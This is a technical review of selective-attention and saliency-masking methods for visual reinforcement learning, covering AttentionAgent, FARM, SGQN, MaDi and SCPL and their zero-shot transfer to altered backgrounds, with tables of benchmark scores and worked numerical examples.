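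In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) tested self-attention in a puzzle called Box-World. Coloured pixels in a small room represent keys and locked boxes, and a key opens a lock of the same colour. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The agent trained on levels that required opening at most four boxes in sequence.

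The agent with self-attention solved over 98% of levels like those in training, while a convolutional agent without it solved less than 75%. With no further training, the self-attention agent solved more than 88% of levels at each of three longer sequence lengths: six, eight and ten boxes. The other agent solved 5% at length six and none at eight or ten. In a second test, the solution required key and lock colours that had appeared in training only on wrong paths. The self-attention agent solved 97% of these levels, and the other agent solved 13%.

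These results are zero-shot, and the differences are large. A natural explanation is that a key and its lock have the same colour, so the network can learn a single rule, "match equal colours", and apply it to every pair of positions. The test puzzles had a new structure, but their backgrounds and textures were the same as in training.

Results in the strategy game StarCraft II were less clear. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents to collect minerals with two soldiers and tested them with five. The best agent with self-attention generalised better than the best agent without self-attention, but results varied a lot between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

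Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, added self-attention to a standard PPO agent and trained it on ten Atari games, with three runs per game. Their main version places one self-attention layer after the first convolutional layer and adds the two layers' outputs together, so the original features stay available. It beat plain PPO in five of the ten games, although the margin was less than 2% in Freeway and Krull. The clearest gain was in Demon Attack, where the score rose from 222,650 to 315,727. In Frostbite the score fell from 2,503 to 1,481.

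They also tried passing on only the output of the attention layer. This makes the layer more like a selector, since later layers can use only its output. With one such layer, the agent beat PPO in two of ten games. With two, it beat PPO in only one, and its Demon Attack score dropped sharply to 5,510. Self-attention apparently worked better as an addition to the ordinary features than as a filter on them. All these results use the highest average scores reached during training, so they don't measure performance on new images.

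Horsch and colleagues turn the architecture of Zambaldi and colleagues into a selector by adding learned masks that cut most of the connections between positions.

### Attention over features

All the designs so far attend to places, but an agent can instead attend to kinds of features. *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches. Each number in a feature vector belongs to a channel, which may respond to, say, red things or things moving left. The paper's agent, FARM, computes one weight between 0 and 1 for each channel and applies it at every position.

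Suppose a row of three positions contains a ball, a triangle and another ball, and that one channel detects balls and another triangles. Feature attention can keep the ball channel and remove the other, leaving (1, 0, 1), which still shows where the balls are. Spatial attention puts half its weight on the first position and half on the third, then averages. The result shows that there are balls, but it also averages the position codes. If the codes from left to right are 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0, the code for the triangle's position. Several wave frequencies, as in the spatial basis of Mott and colleagues, can reveal some of these confusions, but the network has to learn to use them.

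FARM also splits its memory into several small recurrent networks, called modules, each with its own channel weights. In three main tests, Carvalho and colleagues compared FARM with three other agents: an ordinary recurrent agent, Mott and colleagues' agent (spatial attention, one memory), and Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, or RIMs (spatial attention, several modules).

In the first, "dancers" on a grid each perform a sequence of movements, and the agent must then go to the one an instruction describes. Agents were trained with two or four dancers and tested with eight. Only FARM did better than chance, but the other agents had already failed in training.

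In the second, an agent in a 3D room had to place one object on another. Some combinations of objects appeared in training only in a small, empty room and were tested in a larger one with four distractors. FARM reached success rates of about 60% and 80% on two sets of combinations. The agents with spatial attention learned slowly and did poorly until late in training.

The third test gives the best evidence on generalisation. The agent had to carry a key along a hallway to a matching box, past objects that got in the way. It trained on hallways of up to ten segments and was tested on hallways of 20 and 30. In crowded hallways, FARM did about 20% better than Mott and colleagues' agent and about 30% better than RIMs. In emptier hallways, its lead over Mott and colleagues' agent was small at 20 segments and disappeared at 30.

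Carvalho and colleagues conclude that spatial attention "interferes" with the benefits of having several modules. The hallway results support this for generalisation, while the results with dancers and 3D objects mostly show that spatial attention made the tasks harder to learn. An extra experiment in a simple grid world is evidence against their conclusion. Agents trained with at most two distractors and were tested with 11. RIMs, which use spatial attention, succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for both FARM and the ordinary recurrent agent.

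That exception is important because selective attention is supposed to be good at ignoring additional irrelevant objects. Spatial attention seems to help when the agent can ignore most places, and to hurt when it needs to know how several objects move or are arranged.

### Recent versions

*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of a single gaze point, but in soft form. Its layer describes an oval region of the feature grid with five numbers, two for the centre and three for the size and tilt. Features near the centre keep most of their strength, and those further away are weakened. Because this weighting changes smoothly, gradients can train the gaze directly, without REINFORCE.

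Reward alone is a weak signal for where to look, so they add a second one. From stored experience, the method takes an observation and finds others with similar features, one that led to a higher return and one that led to a lower return. It then penalises the gaze by

max(0, D₊ − D₋ + m)

where D₊ and D₋ are the distances from the original observation to the better and worse ones after the gaze has been applied, and m is a margin. With m = 0.2, distances of 0.30 and 0.32 give a penalty of 0.18, so the gaze moves. Distances of 0.10 and 0.50 give no penalty. The gaze should therefore settle on whatever distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, such as the position of a gripper relative to a ball.

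On simulated robot tasks, the full method needed up to 2.52 times less experience than the same algorithm without it, and it solved some tasks that the baseline could not. Lee and colleagues also ran tasks with random clutter, but the clutter was present during training. The second signal, like reward, can contain misleading correlations. If most failures happened to occur against a dark table, the network could learn to direct its gaze at the table.

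*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies top-down attention to planning. The agent represents the scene as a set of objects and uses only a selected few to predict the results of its actions. In custom-built environments, this bottleneck consistently improved performance in unseen environments compatible with what the agent had learned.

### Training scores and transfer

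The Atari medians of Mott and colleagues, their comparison of query types, and all the game and robot results of Mnih and colleagues, Querido and colleagues, Sorokin and colleagues, Manchin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues are scores under training conditions. They show that attention layers can learn from reward and sometimes make learning faster or better. The tests of transfer are fewer:

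| Source | New at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | Familiar fish in an unfamiliar place | Agent reacted; no scores |
| Zambaldi and colleagues | Longer puzzles, new key and lock pairs | Self-attention far ahead |
| Zambaldi and colleagues | Five soldiers instead of two | Varied between runs |
| Carvalho and colleagues | More dancers, larger rooms, longer hallways | Feature attention usually ahead |
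| Carvalho and colleagues | 11 distractors instead of at most two | Spatial attention with modules ahead |
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | Unseen environments | Attention bottleneck ahead |

The detailed results in this table cover new arrangements, numbers or combinations of things the agents had already seen. None involves a repainted background or a video behind the scene, the changes that selective attention should handle best.

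## AttentionAgent and control from ten patch positions

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) tested selective attention on altered scenery. At each time step, AttentionAgent picks ten small patches of the screen and passes only their positions, not their pixels, to its controller, the part that chooses the action. The agent kept most of its score in mildly altered versions of two games, where several other agents lost much of theirs, but it failed when the background was completely new.

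AttentionAgent was inspired by inattentional blindness, psychologists' term for how people who concentrate on one thing often miss something else in plain sight. Tang and colleagues reasoned that this could help an agent, because details that never reach the controller can't disrupt its behaviour.

### From image to ten positions

AttentionAgent shrinks each frame to 96 × 96 pixels and slides a 7 × 7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions along each side, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. With three colour channels, each patch contains 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

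Two small linear layers turn every patch into a query and a key of 4 numbers each. The usual attention formula, with a slightly different scaling, then produces a 529 × 529 matrix of weights in which every row sums to 1. Tang and colleagues interpret this matrix as an election. Each patch has one vote to divide among all the patches, and its row shows how it divides it. The sum of a column is the number of votes that one patch receives. An example with three patches:

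| Votes from | For the marker | For the road edge | For the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Road edge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the agent kept only one patch, it would keep the marker. AttentionAgent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals (K = 10), which cover at most 490 of the image's 9,216 pixels, or about 5%.

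AttentionAgent passes the controller only the row and column of each patch's centre, 20 numbers in all. It discards the contents of the patches, which an ordinary attention layer would average. The controller is an LSTM with 16 units, a type of recurrent network whose memory lets it take into account how the positions change from frame to frame.

The agent can drive from positions alone because the selector and the controller train together, and the selector keeps choosing the same kinds of things. In the racing game, the patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at the turns. Patches on the edge of the road got fewer votes, and open grass got almost none. A selected position therefore means roughly "there is a marker or a road edge here".

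The whole agent has 3,667 parameters. Each of the two linear layers has 147 × 4 weights and 4 biases, or 592 parameters, so together they have 1,184. The controller has the other 2,483. Its LSTM has four internal parts, each with 20 × 16 weights for the inputs, 16 × 16 weights for the memory values and two sets of 16 biases, which makes 4 × (320 + 256 + 32) = 2,432 parameters. The final layer, which turns the LSTM's output into an action, has 16 × 3 weights and 3 biases, or 51 parameters.

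Tang and colleagues say that AttentionAgent has at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. This is true for the largest model in their comparison, which has about 4.7 million parameters, but their PPO agent has 445,955, about 122 times as many as AttentionAgent.

### Evolution instead of gradients

Gradients can't train a hard selector directly, so Tang and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs only the agent's scores. In each generation, it draws 256 versions of the agent from a normal distribution over the parameters and plays several episodes with each. It then moves the distribution towards the versions with the highest average scores.

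CMA-ES also learns a covariance matrix, which describes how parameters should change together. This matrix has 3,667², or about 13 million, entries for AttentionAgent and would have about 200 billion for the PPO agent, so the method is practical only because AttentionAgent is so small. It also needs a lot of experience, since a single generation in the racing game takes 256 × 16 = 4,096 episodes.

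### Tests on altered games

In CarRacing, which shows a car from above, the agent earns 1,000/n points for each tile it visits on a track of n tiles and loses 0.1 points per time step. The task counts as solved at an average score above 900. AttentionAgent averages 914, the score for visiting every tile in 860 time steps (1,000 − 86). In DoomTakeCover, the agent moves left and right to avoid fireballs and earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. This task counts as solved at an average score above 750.

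Tang and colleagues compared AttentionAgent with three other agents. The first uses a world model that learns to compress frames into a short code and reconstruct them from it, and a small controller then acts on the code. The second has the same architecture as the first, but a genetic algorithm evolves it using only the game score. The third is a PPO agent.

None of the agents trained on the altered games. In CarRacing, the colour test uses a colour scale from 0 to 1 and adds one random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 to the colour of the road and another to the colour of the grass. Another test covers the left and right edges of the screen with black bars, and a third places a red blob ahead and to the right of the car, where it rarely hides the road. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over 100 episodes.

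| CarRacing | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

AttentionAgent clearly did best with new colours and side bars. The blob is less informative, because the genetic algorithm lost only 26 points and PPO only 10, compared with 16 for AttentionAgent. Only the world model's score fell sharply.

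Test versions of DoomTakeCover have higher walls, a different floor texture, or a blue sign with text at the top of the screen.

| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |
| AttentionAgent | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |

The differences between the two agents are very large, but the world model is a weak baseline for these tests. Its latent code must encode whatever helps to reconstruct the picture, including the floor and walls, whether or not this matters for dodging fireballs. The comparison omits the other two baselines, which learn their features from the game score. AttentionAgent's drop with higher walls is probably real, but its drop with the text could easily be chance.

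The standard deviations measure variation between episodes played by one trained agent. They don't show how much the results would vary if Tang and colleagues repeated the training, which matters because two agents with the same training score can depend on different features.

Tang and colleagues chose changes that leave the task intact and hide nothing important. They acknowledge that the tests are "catered to attention-based methods". They did not alter the objects that matter, such as the road markers or the fireballs. They expect that their method might do as badly as methods without sparse attention, or worse, if those objects were altered.

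### A second road, a cat and pure noise

Tang and colleagues also report several failures. In one, they added a fake lane next to the real one, and AttentionAgent's attention moved to the fake lane, so the agent crossed over and drove on it. The controller could not distinguish the two lanes because it receives only the positions of road edges, not what the road looks like or where it leads.

When a video of a cat replaced the grass, the car stopped, and the agent selected patches on the cat's white belly instead of the road. The interactive version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* shows a similar failure with footage of a fighting game. It also notes that the attention is purely bottom-up. Mott and colleagues' agent generates its queries from memory, but AttentionAgent's selector has no memory, so it can't use the road's position in the previous frame to reject a cat that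 suddenly appears.

The voting system may make large background changes especially difficult. Grass fills many of the patches in CarRacing, and each of them votes. A blob changes only a few patches, but replacing the grass with a video changes a large share of them and introduces new candidates for selection.

With random noise instead of grass, the agent scored −58 ± 12. (A car that never reaches a new tile in 1,000 steps scores −100.) All the selected patches were on the noise. Tang and colleagues then trained new agents in this noisy environment from scratch, with different numbers of patches:

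| Patches kept (K) | Score after training in noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

These agents learned to drive even though their selectors chose only noise, never the road. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the controller estimated the lane's position from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. If 14 of 20 patches are on the left, for example, the road probably takes up more of the right. This also explains why more patches helped, because they better outline the gap where the road is.

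The result fits poorly with the hypothesis behind the agent, that a narrow bottleneck forces the selector to choose what the task needs. The selector chose distractors, and the controller used them. Narrowing the bottleneck further should have strengthened the effect, but it only lowered the score.

The selector's mathematics may be partly responsible. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, point out that purely linear layers can't select mid-range values such as grey. Suppose three patches have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and one voter scores each patch at 5 times its brightness while another scores it at −5 times. After the softmax, the dark and bright patches each receive 0.82 votes in total, and the grey one receives 0.35. More generally, a patch whose pixels are halfway between those of two other patches can never get more votes than both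 of them. CarRacing's road is grey, and random noise contains both darker and lighter values.

Pinto and Tavares also found that this kind of agent easily gets stuck during evolution. Once the controller has adapted to one way of selecting patches, a different way lowers the score at first, even if it would eventually be better. An agent that started out selecting noise might therefore never have switched to selecting the road.

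### Selection, missing content or a tiny controller

AttentionAgent differs from competing methods in at least three ways that could explain its robustness: it selects a few patches, discards their contents, and uses a tiny controller. Tang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time.

A small controller is not enough for an agent to generalise to unseen observations. The world model's controller has only 867 parameters, about a third as many as AttentionAgent's, yet the world model did worst with the side bars, with the blob and in every Doom test. A small controller has less capacity to memorise details, but it still fails if its input changes too much.

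Discarding the patches' contents probably matters more than the controller's size. If the colours change but the agent selects the same ten patches in the same order, the controller receives the same 20 numbers and takes the same action. If it also received the patches' colours, the change would affect its input directly. Tang and colleagues mention that the agent could pass on colour histograms or convolutional features, but they tested only positions. Testing a version that passed on the contents of the same ten patches would show how much discarding them contributes.

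The effect of selecting patches can't be fully separated from the effect of withholding their content from the controller, though. The positions of all 529 patches are the same in every frame, so without a selector they would carry no information. The controller's only information about the image is which patches the selector chose. Whether the agent is robust to a visual change therefore depends on whether the selector still chooses the same patches.

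kachayev's independent replication, *car-racing-attention-agent*, provides some evidence of how much the selector has to learn. It reproduced the CarRacing score, reaching 903 ± 12 after four days on 32 processors. In a follow-up experiment, kachayev kept the original trained controller and evolved a new selector, which reached 903 within 20 generations. A reduced selector with only 588 parameters reached 736 in the first generation. Progress was much slower with the original selector and a new controller, and the score was still 888 after 179 generations.

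In the original CarRacing, many selectors work with the same controller, and the controller is harder to learn than the selector. The LSTM isn't essential, since a simpler recurrent controller with 659 parameters reached 890. But kachayev did not test any of these agents on altered images, and selectors that score equally on green grass may well respond very differently to a video.

The Doom results have another possible explanation. Pinto and Tavares built a related agent that ignores the fireballs. It tracks the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. The monsters aim at the agent's current position, so their fireballs usually miss if it keeps moving. The agent's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of a retrained AttentionAgent, and Pinto and Tavares suspect that AttentionAgent may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement. If so, a new floor would barely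 affect it because its policy hardly needs the image, and the test would provide little evidence of how well it selects patches.

### Better features for the same selector

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) kept AttentionAgent's selection method but changed its input by putting a new layer, AttentionNeuron, in front of it. The layer cuts the screen into 256 patches and processes each one with the same small network, without information about the patch's position. Each patch's key depends on how the patch has changed over the last few frames and on the agent's previous action.

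A fixed set of queries then combines the patches by weighted averaging. The order of the patches does not affect the result: if values of 10 and 20 have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 13 whichever value comes first. The agent can therefore drive even when the patches arrive in random order. It scored 732 in CarRacing when the patches were reshuffled every 25 time steps, compared with 801 without reshuffling.

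The layer outputs a 32 × 32 grid of learned codes, and AttentionAgent's selector picks ten of them. Tang and Ha trained this combination on the ordinary green background and tested it with four pictures in place of the grass. They also tried NetRand, alone and in front of AttentionAgent. NetRand is a form of data augmentation that passes the training images through a randomly changing layer.

| Agent | Training background | King of Fighters | Mount Fuji | Ukiyo-e | "DS" |
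|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

AttentionAgent alone failed on all four pictures, but with either addition, the same selection method worked well on at least two. An agent that selects ten items can therefore generalise much better, but only if the selector receives suitable features. NetRand's random changes to the training images gave a higher score than the new architecture on Mount Fuji and about the same score on Ukiyo-e. They didn't help at all on King of Fighters, where the new architecture scored 646.

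Tang and Ha suspect that AttentionNeuron removes information that the task doesn't need. But unlike the original agent, it also works with greyscale images, which removes any colour change that doesn't affect brightness, and it receives four frames at a time instead of one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from these differences.

A simpler test of distractors used a cart that has to balance a pole. The AttentionNeuron agent trained with five sensor readings and scored 472. When Tang and Ha added five channels of random noise, it scored 461. An ordinary network trained with each reading duplicated scored 593, but only 137 when noise replaced the duplicates.

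The main drawback is that training takes a lot of computation, about ten days on 256 processors for CarRacing. In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) apply a nonlinear function to the keys so that the agent reaches the same score in fewer steps. They do not aim to improve transfer.

### Regions, mazes and photographs

Another successor, *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT* (Khamesian and Malek, 2021), uses self-attention to pick the important parts of Atari screens for networks whose structure also evolves. Khamesian and Malek report that it scores comparably to other evolutionary methods while using far fewer parameters.

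Pinto and Tavares replaced AttentionAgent's square patches with regions of similar colour. Their method divides a CarRacing frame into an average of about 13 regions and describes each with 11 numbers, such as its size, colour and position. The agent selects a single region and passes only its centre to the controller. With 1,406 parameters, it scored 910 in CarRacing, compared with 889 for AttentionAgent on the same reduced training budget.

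The agent usually selected the smaller area of grass, because this tends to lie in the direction the car has to turn. A person would see the grass as background, but it is the agent's only cue, which a test that replaces the grass with a picture would remove. Pinto and Tavares did not test their agent on altered images.

In *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022) trained versions of AttentionAgent to navigate 3D mazes and tested them in mazes with different layouts, colours and textures. Agents that kept fewer patches scored higher in training but generalised less well, which is further evidence that a narrower bottleneck isn't always better. Using patches that didn't overlap improved generalisation, perhaps because the selected patches could no longer cluster on one spot.

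Adding depth, the distance to each point in the image, also helped. Agents with depth information selected more patches on the floor, on vertical corners and on the apples they had to collect, and fewer on wall patterns and the score display. Training in a larger maze with a randomly placed goal also improved generalisation, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend combining patch selection with varied training environments.

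Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then ran the trained selectors on photographs and videos of real places. The selected patches often fell on features that would be useful for navigation, even in low-contrast pictures with unfamiliar colours. But they judged this by eye, sometimes after raising the number of patches to as many as 80. No agent used the patches to steer a robot.

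## Masks and saliency maps as training signals

Reward alone often does not stop an agent from relying on the wrong part of the image. AttentionAgent learned to drive while selecting only noise, and in the cart example the useful and misleading readings led to the same reward. Some methods therefore add a training signal about where to look. They either train a small network to produce a mask, or compute a saliency map during training and penalise the agent for depending on pixels outside it. Researchers have tested several of these methods on images with completely replaced backgrounds, without further training. They rarely tested the attention layers described earlier in this way.

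### Saliency-guided Q-networks

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduces SGQN, a method that adds two losses to SAC. SGQN starts from SAC's critic, a network that computes Q(o, a), the expected return from taking action a after observation o. The critic and the actor share an encoder.

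During training, SGQN computes a gradient saliency map for Q(o, a), with one value for every number in the observation. It uses guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that blocks negative gradients. It then turns the map into a binary mask M by setting the highest 5% of values (2% in two tasks with small moving objects) to 1 and the rest to 0. An observation of three stacked 84 × 84 colour frames contains 63,504 numbers, so a 5% mask keeps about 3,200.

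The consistency loss compares the critic's output for the full observation with its output for the masked one:

consistency loss = (Q(o, a) − Q(o ⊙ M, a))²

SGQN adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss, equal to the squared difference between the critic's outputs for the full image and the masked one. If the critic outputs 80 for the full image and 70 for the masked one, the penalty is 100.

Suppose a critic has only two inputs, the robot's position x and a background cue b that always equals x in training. It computes Q = 6x + 4b, so when x = b = 10, the output is 100. The gradient is larger for x than for b, so a mask that keeps one input keeps x. The masked output is then 60, and the penalty, which is the squared difference between the two outputs, is 1,600. Changing the weights to 10 and 0 removes the penalty. It also leaves every estimate in training the same, so reward alone could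 not have caused the change, as in the cart example.

But if training had started from Q = 4x + 6b, the mask would have kept b, and the same loss would have moved all the weight to the background. The consistency loss makes the critic depend on fewer inputs, but whether they are the right ones depends on the saliency map.

Bertoin and colleagues added the auxiliary loss to improve the map. SGQN blends the observation with a random photograph, using the overlay augmentation of Hansen and Wang, and passes the result through the encoder. A decoder then has to predict the binary map of the unaltered image from the encoder's features and the action. For each entry in the map, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct value. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. The decoder can only do well if the encoder's features show where the important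 pixels are despite the photograph.

Each loss should make the other more effective. The consistency loss concentrates the critic's gradients on fewer pixels, so the maps contain less noise and make better targets for the decoder. The auxiliary loss makes the features less sensitive to the background, so the critic depends more on the robot and the next maps cover it better.

The maps are essentially random at the start of training. Bertoin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that even a scattered sample preserves most of the information.

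After training, the agent receives the whole, unmasked image. SGQN therefore has no selector that could pick the wrong region in an unfamiliar scene, and its performance there depends on whether the encoder has learned to ignore backgrounds. The consistency loss affects the actor only through this shared encoder.

### What the SGQN ablation isolates

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, with five runs per task. On video hard, SGQN averaged 748. The next best method, SVEA, averaged 468, and SODA averaged 430. Both rely on data augmentation without masks. The lead was much smaller on video easy, where SGQN averaged 906 and the other two each averaged 836.

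The scores depend on how many time steps the agent repeats each action for, and this number varied between tasks. With four repeats in every task, SGQN still led SVEA on video hard, although their scores fell to 688 and 437.

Plain SAC averaged about 125 on video hard, but comparing SGQN with it exaggerates the benefit of focusing, because SAC had barely learned some of the tasks. Even in the training scene, it scored 287 out of 1,000 on walking and 284 on catching a ball in a cup. Part of SGQN's advantage over SAC is therefore that it learned the tasks.

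The ablation, which adds each loss to SAC separately, allows a better comparison:

| Agent | Training scene | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC + consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC + auxiliary loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The last two agents have the same architecture, use the same augmentation and perform equally well in the training scene. They differ only in the consistency loss. On video hard, the agent with the auxiliary loss alone keeps 40% of its training score, and the agent with both losses keeps 80%. This difference comes from the consistency loss rather than from better learning of the task or from the photographs, which both agents trained with.

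The size of the effect varied by task. Adding the consistency loss raised the video hard score from 203 to 782 for the ball in a cup and from 226 to 739 for walking, but only from 769 to 851 for standing.

The consistency loss also helped without augmentation. This is best judged on the two tasks that SAC had learned reasonably well, spinning an object with a finger and swinging up a pole. In the finger task, the loss raised the training score from 829 to 985 and the video hard score from 20 to 352. In the pole task, the training score hardly changed (850 to 863), but the video easy score rose from 398 to 663 and the video hard score from 158 to 228. Even with the loss, agents in both tasks scored less than half as much on video hard as in training.

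The masks may also have caused the doubling by acting as a form of augmentation, since a masked image is an altered image and the consistency loss teaches the critic to give it the same value as the original. Bertoin and colleagues point out this similarity. They also tested SVEA and SODA together, and the combination scored only 401 on video hard, so adding more of the usual augmentation doesn't produce the same gain. However, they did not train an agent with random masks of the same size, which would have shown how much it matters that the masks follow the saliency map.

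A second comparison between agents of equal skill used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a red disc on a table. The test scenes had new colours and textures. SGQN, SODA and SVEA all scored about 32 in training. Averaged over three test scenes, SGQN scored 24.9, SVEA −6.1 and SODA −39.9. In a harder task, putting a peg in a box, SGQN again had the best average, but in one of the three scenes it scored −72 while SODA scored 17.

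The share of pixels to keep is a weak point of the method. Bertoin and colleagues chose it by looking at masked images and judging whether the important parts were still visible. For the pole task, keeping 5% instead of 2% lowered the video hard score from 569 to 457. The share also stays the same throughout a task, although an agent may need more of the image at some moments than others.

### A small mask network trained by reward

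*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) masks the agent's observations both during and after training. A network with three convolutional layers assigns every pixel in a frame a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the frame by these numbers before passing it to the encoder. The mask network adds only about 0.2% to the number of parameters and does not require a preset share of pixels to keep. Grooten and colleagues also tried binary masks but found them harder to train.

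MaDi trains its mask with the critic's usual loss and adds no separate mask loss, so the only supervision comes from reward. If the mask hides something that affects the return, the critic's estimates get worse, and training makes the hidden part visible again.

Masking a background pixel that never changes does not help the critic. If the pixel always has a brightness of 100 and adds 10 to the critic's output, the critic can subtract 10 elsewhere. MaDi therefore also trains on images blended with photographs. The pixel's brightness now varies between 50 and about 178, so its contribution varies between 5 and about 18 even though the correct estimate stays the same. Setting the pixel to zero removes this error. The critic could also remove it by giving the pixel no weight, which is how augmentation can help an agent that has no mask.

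The results fit this explanation closely. MaDi uses SVEA's training procedure, so comparing the two shows the mask's effect with augmentation. The first two columns below show its effect without augmentation. All scores are averages over five runs on video hard.

| Task | SAC | SAC + mask | SVEA | MaDi (SVEA + mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 176 | 190 | 327 | 758 |
| Pole, balance | 314 | 237 | 579 | 827 |
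| Pole, swing up | 140 | 132 | 453 | 619 |
| Finger spin | 21 | 121 | 154 | 358 |
| Walker, stand | 233 | 320 | 847 | 920 |
| Walker, walk | 168 | 95 | 526 | 504 |
| Average | 175 | 183 | 481 | 664 |

The mask raised the average by 183 points with augmentation but made almost no difference without it. MaDi and SVEA scored nearly the same on video easy (863 and 845), so the gain on video hard probably does not come from MaDi having learned the tasks better. Reward can therefore train a useful mask, but apparently only if the training images show which pixels may vary.

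Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could take any value without changing the optimal policy or the value of any action, and conclude that an agent can safely mask distractions. This conclusion holds for masking a single pixel but not always for masking many at once. If a ball covers 50 pixels, changing any one of them leaves the ball recognisable, so each pixel could count as a distraction, yet masking all 50 would hide the ball. In practice the critic's loss helps prevent this, because it measures the effect of the whole mask.

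MaDi was also tested on a real robot arm, which had to move a camera on its tip close to a red circle on a monitor. The arm trained with a plain screen and was then tested with videos playing behind the circle. The table shows the average reward per step near the end of an episode.

| | SAC | RAD (random cropping) | SVEA | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| Videos | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

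MaDi did best in both conditions, but it kept 38% of its reward when the videos appeared, compared with 40% for SVEA. On this robot, the mask seems to have helped the agent learn the task rather than reduced the proportion of reward it lost to the new background. SVEA's training reward varied a lot between runs, so this comparison is less certain than the simulated ones. With the videos on, all the agents moved more slowly, although MaDi often still reached the target.

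Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within them. When Grooten and colleagues ran SGQN on video easy in the standing task, it scored 672, with large differences between runs, whereas Bertoin and colleagues had reported 955. SODA scored 147 in the rerun, compared with a reported 965. Some of the disagreement may come from different settings. In the finger task, SGQN scored 592 in the rerun and 956 in the original paper, but the original score fell to 609 when the agent repeated each action four times instead of twice.

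### Saliency on altered images

SGQN applies its consistency loss only to clean images. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) observed that agents trained this way often responded to different regions once the background changed. Their method, SCPL, therefore computes separate saliency maps for the clean image and its altered copy, masks each image with its own map, and applies the consistency loss to both. It also trains the critic to match the same target value on both images.

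These losses encourage the two maps to be similar without comparing them directly. The robot is the main thing the two images have in common, and a critic that relies on it can satisfy all the losses at once.

SCPL adds two more modules. One predicts the next features and the reward from the current features and action, for both clean and altered images. The other penalises the actor if its action probabilities differ between the clean and altered versions of an image, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This penalty addresses a gap in SGQN, where the additional losses affect the actor only through the encoder.

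Sun and colleagues support the policy module with a theorem. If α is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state (measured by total variation distance), they state that the loss of return is at most

2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage, meaning the most that a single action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average.

The square makes this bound too low for small differences, because the loss grows in proportion to α, not α². Suppose a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, γ is 0.99, and a new background causes one mistake in every 10,000 actions. The agent loses about 0.01 in discounted return, but the bound is only about 0.0002. The bound still holds when the two policies act identically, as does that of Lyu and colleagues.

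On video hard, SCPL averaged 853 over five tasks and three runs, compared with SGQN's published 747. The ablation gives these averages:

| Agent | Video hard |
|---|---|
| SAC | 145 |
| SAC + policy module | 275 |
| SAC + dynamics module | 403 |
| SAC + value module | 733 |
| SAC + value and policy modules | 819 |
| SCPL (all three) | 853 |

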